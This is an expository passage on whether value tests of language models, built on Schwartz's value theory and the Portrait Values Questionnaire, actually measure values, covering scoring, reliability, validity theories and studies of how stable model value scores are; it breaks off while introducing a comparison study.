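# Construct validity of value measurements in language models, and whether a model can write text that carries a given value

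## What does a value test of a language model consist of?

A value test scores a language model on each of several values, such as benevolence, power or tradition. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. The simplest tests give the model a psychological questionnaire and record its answers. Others present situations, or possible replies to a user's question, and calculate the scores from what the model picks, rates or writes. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi et al., 2025) had 44 models rate such replies. Most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition.

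Researchers use scores from value tests to compare models, to check a model's output against the values its developers intended, and to see how a model portrays groups of people. Whether a score labelled "benevolence" reflects benevolence depends on the theory behind the label, the texts in the test, and the arithmetic used to calculate the score.

### Values and the Schwartz circle

Many of these tests take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Values are more general than attitudes, which concern particular things. For example, concern for equality is a value, while support for a higher minimum wage is an attitude. People also rank their values. Almost everyone approves of both kindness and success, but people differ in which they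 choose when the two conflict.

Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, coordination with others, and the survival of groups. To check whether the list was complete, researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought were missing. The added items correlated with the existing values as expected, and no eleventh value appeared.

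| Value | What a person who holds it strongly seeks | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
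| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint, so as not to upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
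| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |

The rows follow the circular order given in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016), which closes with security next to power. Values farther apart on the circle conflict more. Power and achievement are neighbours because a person can often pursue both with one action. Achievement is far from benevolence because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Two oppositions summarise the circle: self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and openness to change against conservation.

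The circle also yields testable predictions. If voting for a left-wing party has its highest correlation with universalism and its lowest with security, its correlations with the other eight values should decrease steadily in both directions around the circle from universalism to security. Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure from samples in 67 nations.

The borders between the ten values are partly a convention. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) describes the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they find useful, and a later version of the theory has 19. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) measured 15 of those 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. Anyone who labels texts with values has to work with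 these imprecise borders, such as the one between benevolence and universalism, which differ mainly in whose welfare is at stake.

### How people answer the questionnaire, and how researchers score it

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the ten values indirectly. Each item describes a person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. One of the two power items describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and the other describes someone who wants people to respect and obey them. Schwartz justifies this format by assuming that people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them in a portrait of someone else.

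The best-known short version has 21 items, three for universalism and two for each other value. The European Social Survey, which runs every two years, began using this version in 2002 and replaced it with 20 shorter items in its twelfth round, in 2025–26. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues built their test for language models on the 21-item version.

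GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, sets out the scoring. Respondents choose one of six answers, from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all". The researcher reverses these codes, so that a high number means high importance, and averages the items for each value. For most comparisons the researcher then subtracts the respondent's mean over all the items, a step known as centring:

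centred score for a value = mean rating of that value's items − mean rating of all items

Suppose Anna's two benevolence ratings average 5.5 and all her ratings together average 5.2. Ben's figures are 4.5 and 3.4. Anna has the higher raw score, but subtracting each person's overall average gives Anna a centred score of +0.3 and Ben +1.1. Ben's is higher because he rates benevolence much further above his other values. Centring corrects for some people's habit of choosing high numbers whatever the item. Schwartz's other reason for centring, which Borg and Bardi quote, is that trade-offs between values drive behaviour, so a researcher should measure the importance of each value relative to the others.

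Borg and Bardi themselves doubt that the mean rating that centring removes is always noise. A person who rates every portrait low may care less about guiding principles. Centring also changes what a correlation means. Borg and Bardi cite an analysis of 60 studies in which valuing power correlated with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −.57 when researchers centred the ratings and at −.25 when they did not. The centred correlation is with how much a person values power relative to everything else they value, while the uncentred one is with how much they value power alone.

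The deviations of all the items from their common mean sum to zero, so no respondent, whether a person or a language model, can score above zero on every value. A higher rating for one value also lowers the centred scores of all the others.

### Consistent scores and correct scores

Researchers can't observe a value directly, so they infer it from answers or behaviour. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the word for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner psychological state behind them.

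Reliability is the consistency of a score across items, occasions or raters. A reliable score can still lack construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct. Psychologists have long disagreed about what evidence is required.

A model that answers "like me" to every portrait, which scores 5 after reversal, gets a raw benevolence score of 5.0 each time it takes the test, and its two benevolence items agree perfectly. But its power score is also 5.0, so the scores measure a tendency to agree, which psychologists call acquiescence. Centring reveals this because all ten scores drop to zero. It doesn't correct for a model that gives high ratings to whatever sounds admirable. Such a model would rate the benevolence portraits above the power portraits every time, and the difference would remain after centring. Han and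 colleagues think the common pattern in their 44 models is probably explained by training for safe and helpful behaviour, which favours socially desirable responses.

Their reliability figures illustrate why consistent answers are weak evidence that a test measures values. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the items for one value draw more similar answers. Across the models, alpha ranged from .76 for tradition to .96 for power, while Schwartz reports an average of only .57 for people who answer the 21-item PVQ. This does not show that the test measures values better in models than the PVQ does in people, because alpha also generally rises with the number of items, and the PVQ has only two or three per value. A shared preference for admirable text would raise alpha as well.

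The PVQ does not always separate the values it is meant to measure. In a statistical model that GESIS fitted to German answers from 2012, power and achievement correlated at .98, so they were almost indistinguishable in that sample. Across 71 samples, Schwartz found better separation, with the 21 items distinguishing all ten values in 79 per cent of them.

### Three roles, and four uses of a generator

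Value tests of language models often involve three roles. The subject model is the model whose values the test is meant to measure. The generator is a model that researchers instruct to write text or give answers expressing a chosen value, called the target value. The scorer decides which value a text expresses and how strongly. It may be a person, a language model or a smaller program trained to classify text. One model can fill more than one role.

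Researchers use generators in four ways. The most direct is to write the test's items or answer options. Han and colleagues collected 104 questions from chatbot logs and advice forums and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five replies to each. They first asked for replies that each expressed a specified value, but only 11.25 per cent matched the intended value. They then asked for varied replies and used people's answers to determine which value each reply measured. On average, 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and the same people filled in the PVQ. The researchers included a reply in the benevolence scale if its ratings had a correlation of at least .3 with the raters' own benevolence scores.

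A generator can also simulate respondents with known values, so that a researcher can check whether a test recovers those values. The researcher may specify a value profile or use the average of a real group. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas such as "male" or "female" and compared its scores with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. The male persona scored 0.51 higher on conformity than the female one, while the difference among the people surveyed was 0.02. A researcher who used these personas to represent real men and women would therefore be checking the test against the wrong values.

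The third use is to write training data for a scorer. A researcher who needs a cheap classifier can have a model generate a thousand texts for each value and train the classifier on them, with the target value as the label. The classifier learns whatever the generator put into the texts, including its mistakes.

In the fourth use, researchers test the generator itself. They steer a model towards a value by prompting it, changing its internal activations or training it further, and then test whether its value score moves. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o towards benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They conclude that the model lacks a deep grasp of benevolence. The benevolence score might also have had little room to rise, or the items might have measured something other than the value they were assigned to.

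### One item, from instruction to score

An invented test item shows where these faults can arise. A user writes that her neighbour has broken a leg and asks whether she should offer help even though she is busy. A researcher instructs a generator to write a reply that expresses benevolence, and it produces, "Offer to do her shopping this week. The other neighbours would think badly of you if you didn't."

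The meaning of a value can already shift in the instruction. In Schwartz's theory, benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, but the ordinary English word covers goodwill towards anyone. If the instruction doesn't define the word, the model may well write appeals on behalf of distant strangers, which belong under universalism in his theory.

In this case the generator produced a value close to the intended one but supplied the wrong motive, because the reply recommends a kind act for fear of disapproval. According to Schwartz, benevolence gives people an inner reason to cooperate, whereas conformity leads them to cooperate to avoid bad outcomes for themselves. By that standard the reply expresses conformity, though a quick reader may notice only the kindness.

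The researcher then labels the reply with a value. If the researcher labels it benevolence only because the model was told to express benevolence, nobody has checked that it does. A scorer can check, but scorers also make mistakes. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, and the first choice matched the reference label 68.3 per cent of the time. The result also depends on whether the researcher asks people which value a text expresses or how much they agree with it. Informed readers may name one value, while the people who agree most with the text may hold another.

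The subject model then receives the item with the question "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" The model answers 5. It may be responding to the advice, the reason or both, and the wording of the prompt or the order of the answer options may have affected the score. Han and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over six prompts, three of which listed the options in reverse. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to prompt format, but it doesn't correct an item that expresses conformity and is labeled as benevolence.

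A value's centred score depends on every item in the test, because it is the average for that value's items minus the average for all items. Suppose the test has ten items for each of the ten values, the benevolence items average 5.0, and all items together average 4.2. The centred benevolence score is +0.8. If the generator had written the power items as crude villainy, so that the subject model rated them 1 instead of 4, the overall average would fall to 3.9 and the benevolence score would rise to +1.1, even though no answer to a benevolence item had changed.

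Finally, someone interprets the number. The claim "This model values benevolence" goes further than the data, which show only that the model gives high ratings to replies filed under benevolence. The claim also implies something about the advice the model would write for the woman with the injured neighbour, but the model wrote no advice in this test.

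## What evidence would show that a value score measures a value?

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional associations, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes this definition as a consensus reached after a century of disagreement. Under this definition, a score can support a claim about how a model rates replies without supporting one about the advice it would write.

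The definition doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, or whether a model's score can be valid if the model has nothing like a value. Psychologists have given different answers to both questions, mostly with people in mind.

### Laws that connect a value to other things

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with attributes for which no single observation is an adequate standard for checking a test. An employer can compare aptitude test scores with later job performance, but nobody can measure anxiety or benevolence directly to check a questionnaire.

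Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they need more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl then add imaginary findings that anxiety explains and ambition doesn't: the test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

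Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe a nomological network. The construct gets its meaning from these links. The Schwartz circle is part of such a network, since it predicts how each value correlates with the other nine and with behaviour such as voting. If a predicted correlation does not appear, either of the two measures or the theory may be wrong.

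Experiments can test the network too. Cronbach and Meehl describe giving people the same test twice, once with an instruction to tell the truth and once with an instruction to impress an employer. If the scores differ widely, they are less informative about how a person typically behaves. Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which is evidence for the test's validity if it improves both schoolwork and test scores, and evidence against it if it improves only the scores. The same reasoning applies to steering a language model. If prompting a model to be benevolent raises its ratings of benevolent replies but doesn't change the advice it writes, the ratings are a poor measure of benevolence.

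Cronbach and Meehl also warn that "High internal consistency may lower validity." Items should correlate strongly only if the theory of the attribute implies that they do. A universalism scale of near-identical items about recycling would have high internal consistency but miss most of what universalism covers.

To apply this account to language models, a researcher needs laws that hold for models. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute of people, and the evidence for Schwartz's circle comes from people. The researcher would have to say in advance what a model with a high benevolence score should choose and write, and what the score should be unrelated to, such as answer length.

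Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores does not reflect creativity. A correlation of .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity suggests, more tentatively, that at least 36 per cent (.60 squared) does. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36 and 84 per cent.

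### How a value could produce an answer

Many statistical checks of a test rest on a latent factor model, in which an unobserved construct produces the observed answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, write it in this form:

answer to an item = constant + loading × construct + error

The loading is how much the answer rises, on average, when the construct rises by one unit. If a benevolence item has a loading of 0.8, two models that differ by one unit of benevolence will differ by an average of 0.8 rating points on that item. An item with a loading of zero provides no information about benevolence. The constant is the expected answer when the construct is zero, and it differs between items because some replies are easier to agree with than others.

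Random error makes two measures agree less than the things they measure. To see by how much, treat each score as a consistent part plus an error that has no relation to anything else. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of the two scores, but they do enlarge each score's variance. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks. Reliability is the consistent part's share of a score's variance, which gives the attenuation formula:

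observed correlation = correlation of the consistent parts × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Low reliability greatly reduces the correlation between short scales. If the PVQ's average alpha of .57 is a fair estimate of its scales' reliability, two such scales that measured the same value would correlate at only .57. A correlation of .50 between two short value tests is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

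The formula deals only with random error. The consistent part of a score includes everything that recurs from item to item, whether it comes from the value or from a habit of giving high ratings. A more realistic model has a term for the second kind:

answer to an item = constant + loading × construct + method loading × method effect + error

Someone who has given only one test can't separate the construct from the method effect, because both make the answers consistent.

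### Two values and three methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to separate an attribute's effect on a score from the effect of the method used to measure it. The researcher measures several attributes, each by several methods, and correlates every score with every other. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the design as partly an attempt to give researchers a practical procedure, which the nomological network had not supplied.

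The design follows from how Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same attribute by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Measures of the same attribute by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different attributes should not correlate strongly (discriminant validity).

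Suppose many language models take three tests of benevolence and self-direction. In the first they rate portraits, in the second they choose between replies, and in the third they write advice that a scorer rates for each value. The two values lie two steps apart on the Schwartz circle, so assume they correlate weakly, at .25.

The table gives invented results for two situations, both calculated from the factor model with a method effect. Where validity holds, the value accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the portrait and choice scores and 49 per cent in the writing scores. Method effects account for 16 per cent in the portrait scores and 9 per cent in the other two. Where method effects dominate, the value accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in every test, and the method accounts for 71 per cent in the portrait scores, 64 per cent in the choice scores and 49 per cent in the writing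 scores. The figures are the same whichever of the two values comes first.

| Scores compared | Methods | Validity holds | Method effects dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value, same method (reliability) | Portraits | .80 | .80 |
| | Choices | .73 | .73 |
| | Writing | .58 | .58 |
| Same value, different methods | Portraits and choices | .64 | .09 |
| | Portraits and writing | .56 | .09 |
| | Choices and writing | .56 | .09 |
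| Different values, same method | Portraits | .32 | .73 |
| | Choices | .25 | .66 |
| | Writing | .21 | .51 |
| Different values, different methods | Portraits and choices | .16 | .02 |
| | Portraits and writing | .14 | .02 |
| | Choices and writing | .14 | .02 |

The reliabilities are identical in the two situations, so a researcher who reported only reliability could not tell them apart. The other rows differ sharply. Campbell and Fiske require correlations between different measures of the same value to be well above zero, and .56 to .64 meets that standard while .09 doesn't. They also require these correlations to be higher than the correlations between different values measured by different methods. This second requirement is weak by itself, since both situations meet it, even the one where the correlation is only .09, compared with .02.

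A harder requirement is that two measures of the same value agree more than measures of different values that share a method. Where validity holds, the lowest correlation between measures of the same value (.56) is well above the highest between measures of different values (.32). Where method effects dominate, a model's benevolence rating correlates far more strongly with its self-direction rating (.73) than with its benevolent choices (.09). A researcher who used only the portraits might conclude that benevolence and self-direction nearly coincide in language models.

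Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is that the attributes correlate in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares. This check needs at least three values, because two have only one correlation between them. For all ten of Schwartz's values, the Schwartz circle gives the expected pattern.

Correcting for unreliability does not make the failed tests pass. Dividing the correlation between portraits and writing by √(.80 × .58) raises it from .56 to .82 in the valid case, but only from .09 to .13 in the other.

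Campbell and Fiske found that real data often resembled the right-hand column. In a 1934 study, classmates rated schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure both. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at .13.

The design detects a method effect only if the methods don't share it. This is a weakness when testing language models, because a trained preference for admirable text could raise benevolence scores and lower power scores in the portraits, the choices and the writing alike. The methods would then agree, and the two values would appear opposed, as Schwartz's theory predicts. Comparing values that sound equally admirable, such as benevolence and self-direction, reduces this risk.

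### An argument from several kinds of evidence

Psychologists once treated content, prediction and constructs as separate types of validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined them as evidence about what a score means. He names two main threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a benevolence test would if it covered only favours to neighbours. It can also pick up consistent differences unrelated to the construct, which would happen if the benevolence test gave any polite reply a high score. Familiar material can cause this second problem too. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know, and a published questionnaire may similarly be in a language model's training data.

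Messick also counts the social consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity. He distinguishes harm caused by an accurate description, which is a matter for policy, from harm caused by a test that is too narrow or measures something irrelevant.

Messick doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, as long as the evidence as a whole makes a compelling case. This leaves a researcher with a long list of possible studies and little help in choosing among them. Kane (1990) makes this point in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. The literature explained in detail how to run each kind of study, but said much less about which studies a particular test needed.

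Kane proposes writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, which he calls the interpretive argument, and then looking for evidence on its weakest assumptions. For example, an argument from high ratings to the claim that a model would give benevolent advice assumes that the ratings depend on the content of the replies rather than the prompt's format, that the items represent benevolence as a whole, that benevolence rather than general admirability explains the ratings, and that what holds for ratings also holds for writing. The narrower claim that the model rates such replies highly doesn't require the last two assumptions.

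Messick criticised the 1985 edition of the *Standards* because its wording could let a tester rely on one kind of evidence. Kane worries instead that, without guidance, testers will collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. For a value test, that is usually Cronbach's alpha, because a researcher can calculate it from answers already collected.

### Whether the value has to exist

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, calls a test valid if and only if the statement "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. On this view, evidence can give people reasons to believe the statement, but neither the amount of evidence nor the consequences of using the test make it true.

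This standard is demanding for a language model. The model would have to contain something that can properly be called benevolence, and differences in it would have to cause differences in the ratings. Ye and colleagues' looser definition doesn't meet the standard, because it treats a value as a pattern in the model's responses, and that pattern can't also be the cause of the responses.

Statistics from many models won't establish whether a score measures a value in one of them. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor model of differences between individuals doesn't support causal conclusions about a single individual. A factor that explains why 44 models give different ratings may not correspond to anything inside any particular model.

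The factor may also reflect something other than the intended construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined factor models of ability tests for language models and found that the dominant factor appeared to reflect model size. Size has no equivalent in the human samples for which psychologists developed these methods. In value tests, the dominant factor could similarly reflect the amount of safety training.

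Suppose models with more safety training score higher on a benevolence test and also write kinder advice. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, this correlation would support the claim that the test measures benevolence, unless a rival explanation predicted it equally well. Borsboom and colleagues would ask whether benevolence or a general preference for admirable text produces both results. Both camps would learn from testing the models in situations where the benevolent reply sounds less admirable than the alternative. If the predictions kept succeeding but researchers found nothing in the models that corresponds to benevolence, Cronbach and Meehl's account would let them keep the construct as a summary of how the models behave, but on Borsboom's account the test would be invalid.

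*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three of these positions for tests of model abilities. Freiesleben prefers the nomological network because Borsboom's account requires strong assumptions about what exists, while the argument-based account does too little to explain what a construct means. His reasoning only partly applies to values. Schwartz supplies a detailed network for people, but researchers still have to show which parts of it hold for models.

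### Five kinds of evidence for a value test

The current *Standards* recommend that testers set out an argument for each interpretation of a score. *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments* describes two ways to organise this argument, by Kane's chain of assumptions or by the five sources of evidence that the *Standards* list. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the five sources to sort the threats to psychological tests of language models. The table below adapts them to a benevolence score.

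| Source of evidence | Check | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Content: whether the items cover the value | Have readers who know Schwartz's definitions sort the items without seeing the labels. Look for the items in public text. | Readers place many items under conformity or universalism, or the items cover only one kind of favour. The model can complete the items word for word. |
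| Response process: what produces the answers | Reorder and relabel the answer options. Separately, keep an item's advice and change the reason for it. | New option labels move the ratings as much as a new reason does. |
| Internal structure: how the items relate to each other | Test many models, and see whether items group by value and values follow the circular order. | One factor, from admirable to unattractive text, accounts for most differences between models. |
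| Relations to other variables | Compare the score with choices and free writing, and with things benevolence should not predict, such as model size. | Ratings of different values agree more closely than ratings and choices for the same value. The score rises with size and predicts nothing about the model's advice. |
| Consequences of using the score | Follow what happens when developers select or train models by it. | Scores rise while the advice stays the same, or people mistake a stereotype from the training data for a value of the model. |

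The response-process row is especially important for language models. Lin describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Models have also agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. If answers depend this much on format, their correlations are hard to interpret, even when they fit a theory well.

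The checks on internal structure and on relations with other variables also require many respondents. Correlations can only be measured across respondents that differ, so a researcher has to test a varied set of models or deliberately change one model. Running one model fifty times with the same prompt shows how stable its answers are, but doesn't provide fifty respondents with different values.

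### Whether tests made for people can work for models

Sühr and colleagues object to giving human tests to language models at all. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

They object that psychologists choose and calibrate a test's items on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model doesn't belong to it. The loadings that made the items informative for those adults may be different for models. They also object that the construct itself may not apply to models. Human personality and values describe regularities in the lives of people who have bodies and relationships, and a completely different set of attributes may be the most useful way to describe regularities in models.

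They also warn against treating human-looking scores as evidence of personality. On a common personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores run from 2.89 to 3.66. The questionnaire reverses the scoring of some items, so a model that gives the same answer to every item can land in that range. A test that checks only whether a model's average looks human is therefore very hard to fail.

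A statistical check called measurement invariance can test part of the objection. A test is invariant across two groups if respondents with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of answers in both groups. In the factor model, this means that the constants, loadings and errors match. If only the loadings match, a one-unit difference in benevolence has the same effect on the ratings of people and of models, but the same rating may still indicate different levels of benevolence. For instance, a model trained to be agreeable might give every kind reply an extra point, so its average could not be compared with a human average. Sühr and colleagues regard invariance as necessary for comparing people with models. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between people and models.

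The reply is that researchers can establish validity separately for models. Messick's theory allows this, since he applies the principles of validity to scores for groups, institutions and objects, including scores for the quality of works of art. Sühr and colleagues themselves want tests designed for AI systems, with new evidence at each stage. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow for a model producing the behaviour by a different mechanism.

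The reply is sound but incomplete, because researchers must first define what a value means for a language model. Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for the people one is close to, and a language model has no friends or relatives. A researcher might substitute the user, or the people close to the user. These are different constructs, and a test could be valid for one but not the other. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem with two psychologists who both study aggressiveness. One means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces one that a test works convinces the other that it doesn't.

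Han and colleagues selected replies by human ratings, which show that the replies appeal to people with certain values. This is better evidence than the generator's instruction alone, but it doesn't show whether a model's rating of the same reply depends on anything like that value. Only evidence from models can show that. Researchers have since compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices and writing, and have tried to validate tests on simulated respondents.

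### How often researchers check

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing language models) from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. That count was generous, because it included articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. In 35.2 per cent of the articles, researchers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and in 16.0 per cent they used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

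Most articles (78.2 per cent) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions or values), such as those for harmlessness. Language models wrote at least some of the items in 31.2 per cent of the benchmarks. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (.52 on an index that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

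Researchers check scorers more, but usually in only one way. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 27 papers from eight leading social science journals in which researchers used language models to measure social concepts, mostly by labelling text. The papers contained 50 measurement tasks. The researchers reported no validation for 8 of them, and assessed only one aspect of validity for 28 of the other 42. They usually compared the model's labels with a reference such as human labels. In 29 tasks they named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. A close match with human labels is then hard to interpret, because the people and the model may have used different definitions.

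Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. An established questionnaire may therefore lack good evidence of validity even for the population it was designed for. The PVQ does have supporting evidence, including tests of the circular structure in many countries, but all of it comes from people's answers.

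## Do questionnaires, choices and free writing give a model the same values?

Psychologists expect a person's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to stay about the same after a conversation about chess. Researchers can't assume this of a language model, because it calculates its answer from the item and everything that precedes it. An earlier conversation, a new instruction or a different order of options may change the score. Unless the answers are reasonably stable, comparing them with the model's choices or writing means little.

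### Stability over repetition and context

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested 21 models with the 40-item PVQ. Each model first exchanged a few messages with a second copy of itself that played a human user. The opening message set the topic: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. They then gave the model each item separately, so that no answer could influence another, and correlated the model's ranking of the ten values after one topic with its ranking after another.

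The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an average correlation of .84 between its value rankings on different topics. Meta's LLaMa-2-70b-chat had .47, and the same model without chat training had .17. At .17, a model's ranking after a joke gives almost no information about its ranking after a question on chess. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may be more stable.

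The researchers also told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, and checked whether the same characters scored highest on a given value after conversations on different topics. This kind of stability was only .43 for the best model, and it fell as the conversations got longer.

Repeating an item without changing the context gives much steadier results. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model the same items 30 times in separate conversations, and scores from different runs correlated at .965 or higher. A researcher who reports only this kind of repetition will overestimate how stable the scores are in actual use.

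### Whether a model's answers follow the Schwartz circle

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, had six models complete a 57-item version of the PVQ hundreds of times. This version covers the 19 values of Schwartz's later theory. They compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, starting with the order of importance of the values. Then they placed the values on a flat map, with highly correlated values close together, and measured how far the models' map differed from the human one.

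With the plain questionnaire instructions, the models' answers did not resemble those of a group of people. They came close when the researchers added "Answer as a person that is" and a phrase describing one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The order of the values then resembled the human order, and the correlations between the values formed the Schwartz circle.

This result shows what the models have learnt about people. The researchers created the main difference between respondents by assigning each a value, and the phrases covered the same values as the questionnaire. The model had to fill in the rest, for instance by giving a strict rule-follower low ratings for excitement. It can do that if it has learnt from human text which values go together, whether or not it has values of its own. The models also saw all 57 items at once, so they could make later answers fit earlier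 ones.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses five value dimensions developed for language models instead of Schwartz's ten values. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with each other and negatively with risk-taking. Each model's profile was also fairly stable across two very different sets of prompts, one of them designed to provoke unsafe answers, with an average correlation of .87. Both results come from a single measurement procedure, so the .87 is closer to reliability than to validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The negative correlations with risk-taking could also reflect one general difference between models, such as the amount of safety training.

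### How a general habit produces high internal consistency

A general answering habit could by itself produce alphas as high as Value Portrait's .76 to .96. When the items in a scale have similar variances, alpha depends on the number of items (k) and their average correlation with each other (r):

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Han and colleagues calculated alpha across models, so two items correlate if the models that rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. Suppose the only consistent difference between models is that some rate most replies higher than others do. If this difference accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in each item's ratings and the rest is random, any two items correlate at .25, whichever values they belong to. Ten power items would then have an alpha of .77, and forty would have .93. But forty items picked at random from all ten values would also have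 an alpha of .93. To show that a scale's alpha is at least partly due to the value it is meant to measure, a researcher would have to compare it with the alphas of equally long scales that mix items from different values.

A shared preference for admirable text has the same effect. Power may have the highest alpha because training taught some models more strongly than others to reject unattractive replies.

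Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, examined how consistently each of eight open models rated items that belonged to the same value. On average, an item's value explained 53 per cent of the variance in a model's PVQ ratings, compared with 23 per cent when the researchers shuffled the value labels. A model that preferred portraits of admirable people could also produce this result.

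The models could also tell what the questionnaire measured. Song and colleagues showed seven models each item with a value's definition and asked whether the item measured that value. The average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct matches or reports false ones, was .68 for the 40-item PVQ and .10 for Value Portrait. A portrait of somebody who wants to be rich is obviously about power, so a model that has learnt which values an assistant should endorse can answer consistently. The score for Value Portrait may also be low because its labels record which people agreed with a reply, and the reply itself may contain no sign of the value.

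### Ratings, choices and free answers about the same situations

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of answering the same 5,144 situations across 35 configurations, each an open model with fixed settings. The situations came from four collections: 104 questions from Value Portrait, 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 680 short moral choices. Value Portrait supplies five responses to each situation, and the other three collections supply two.

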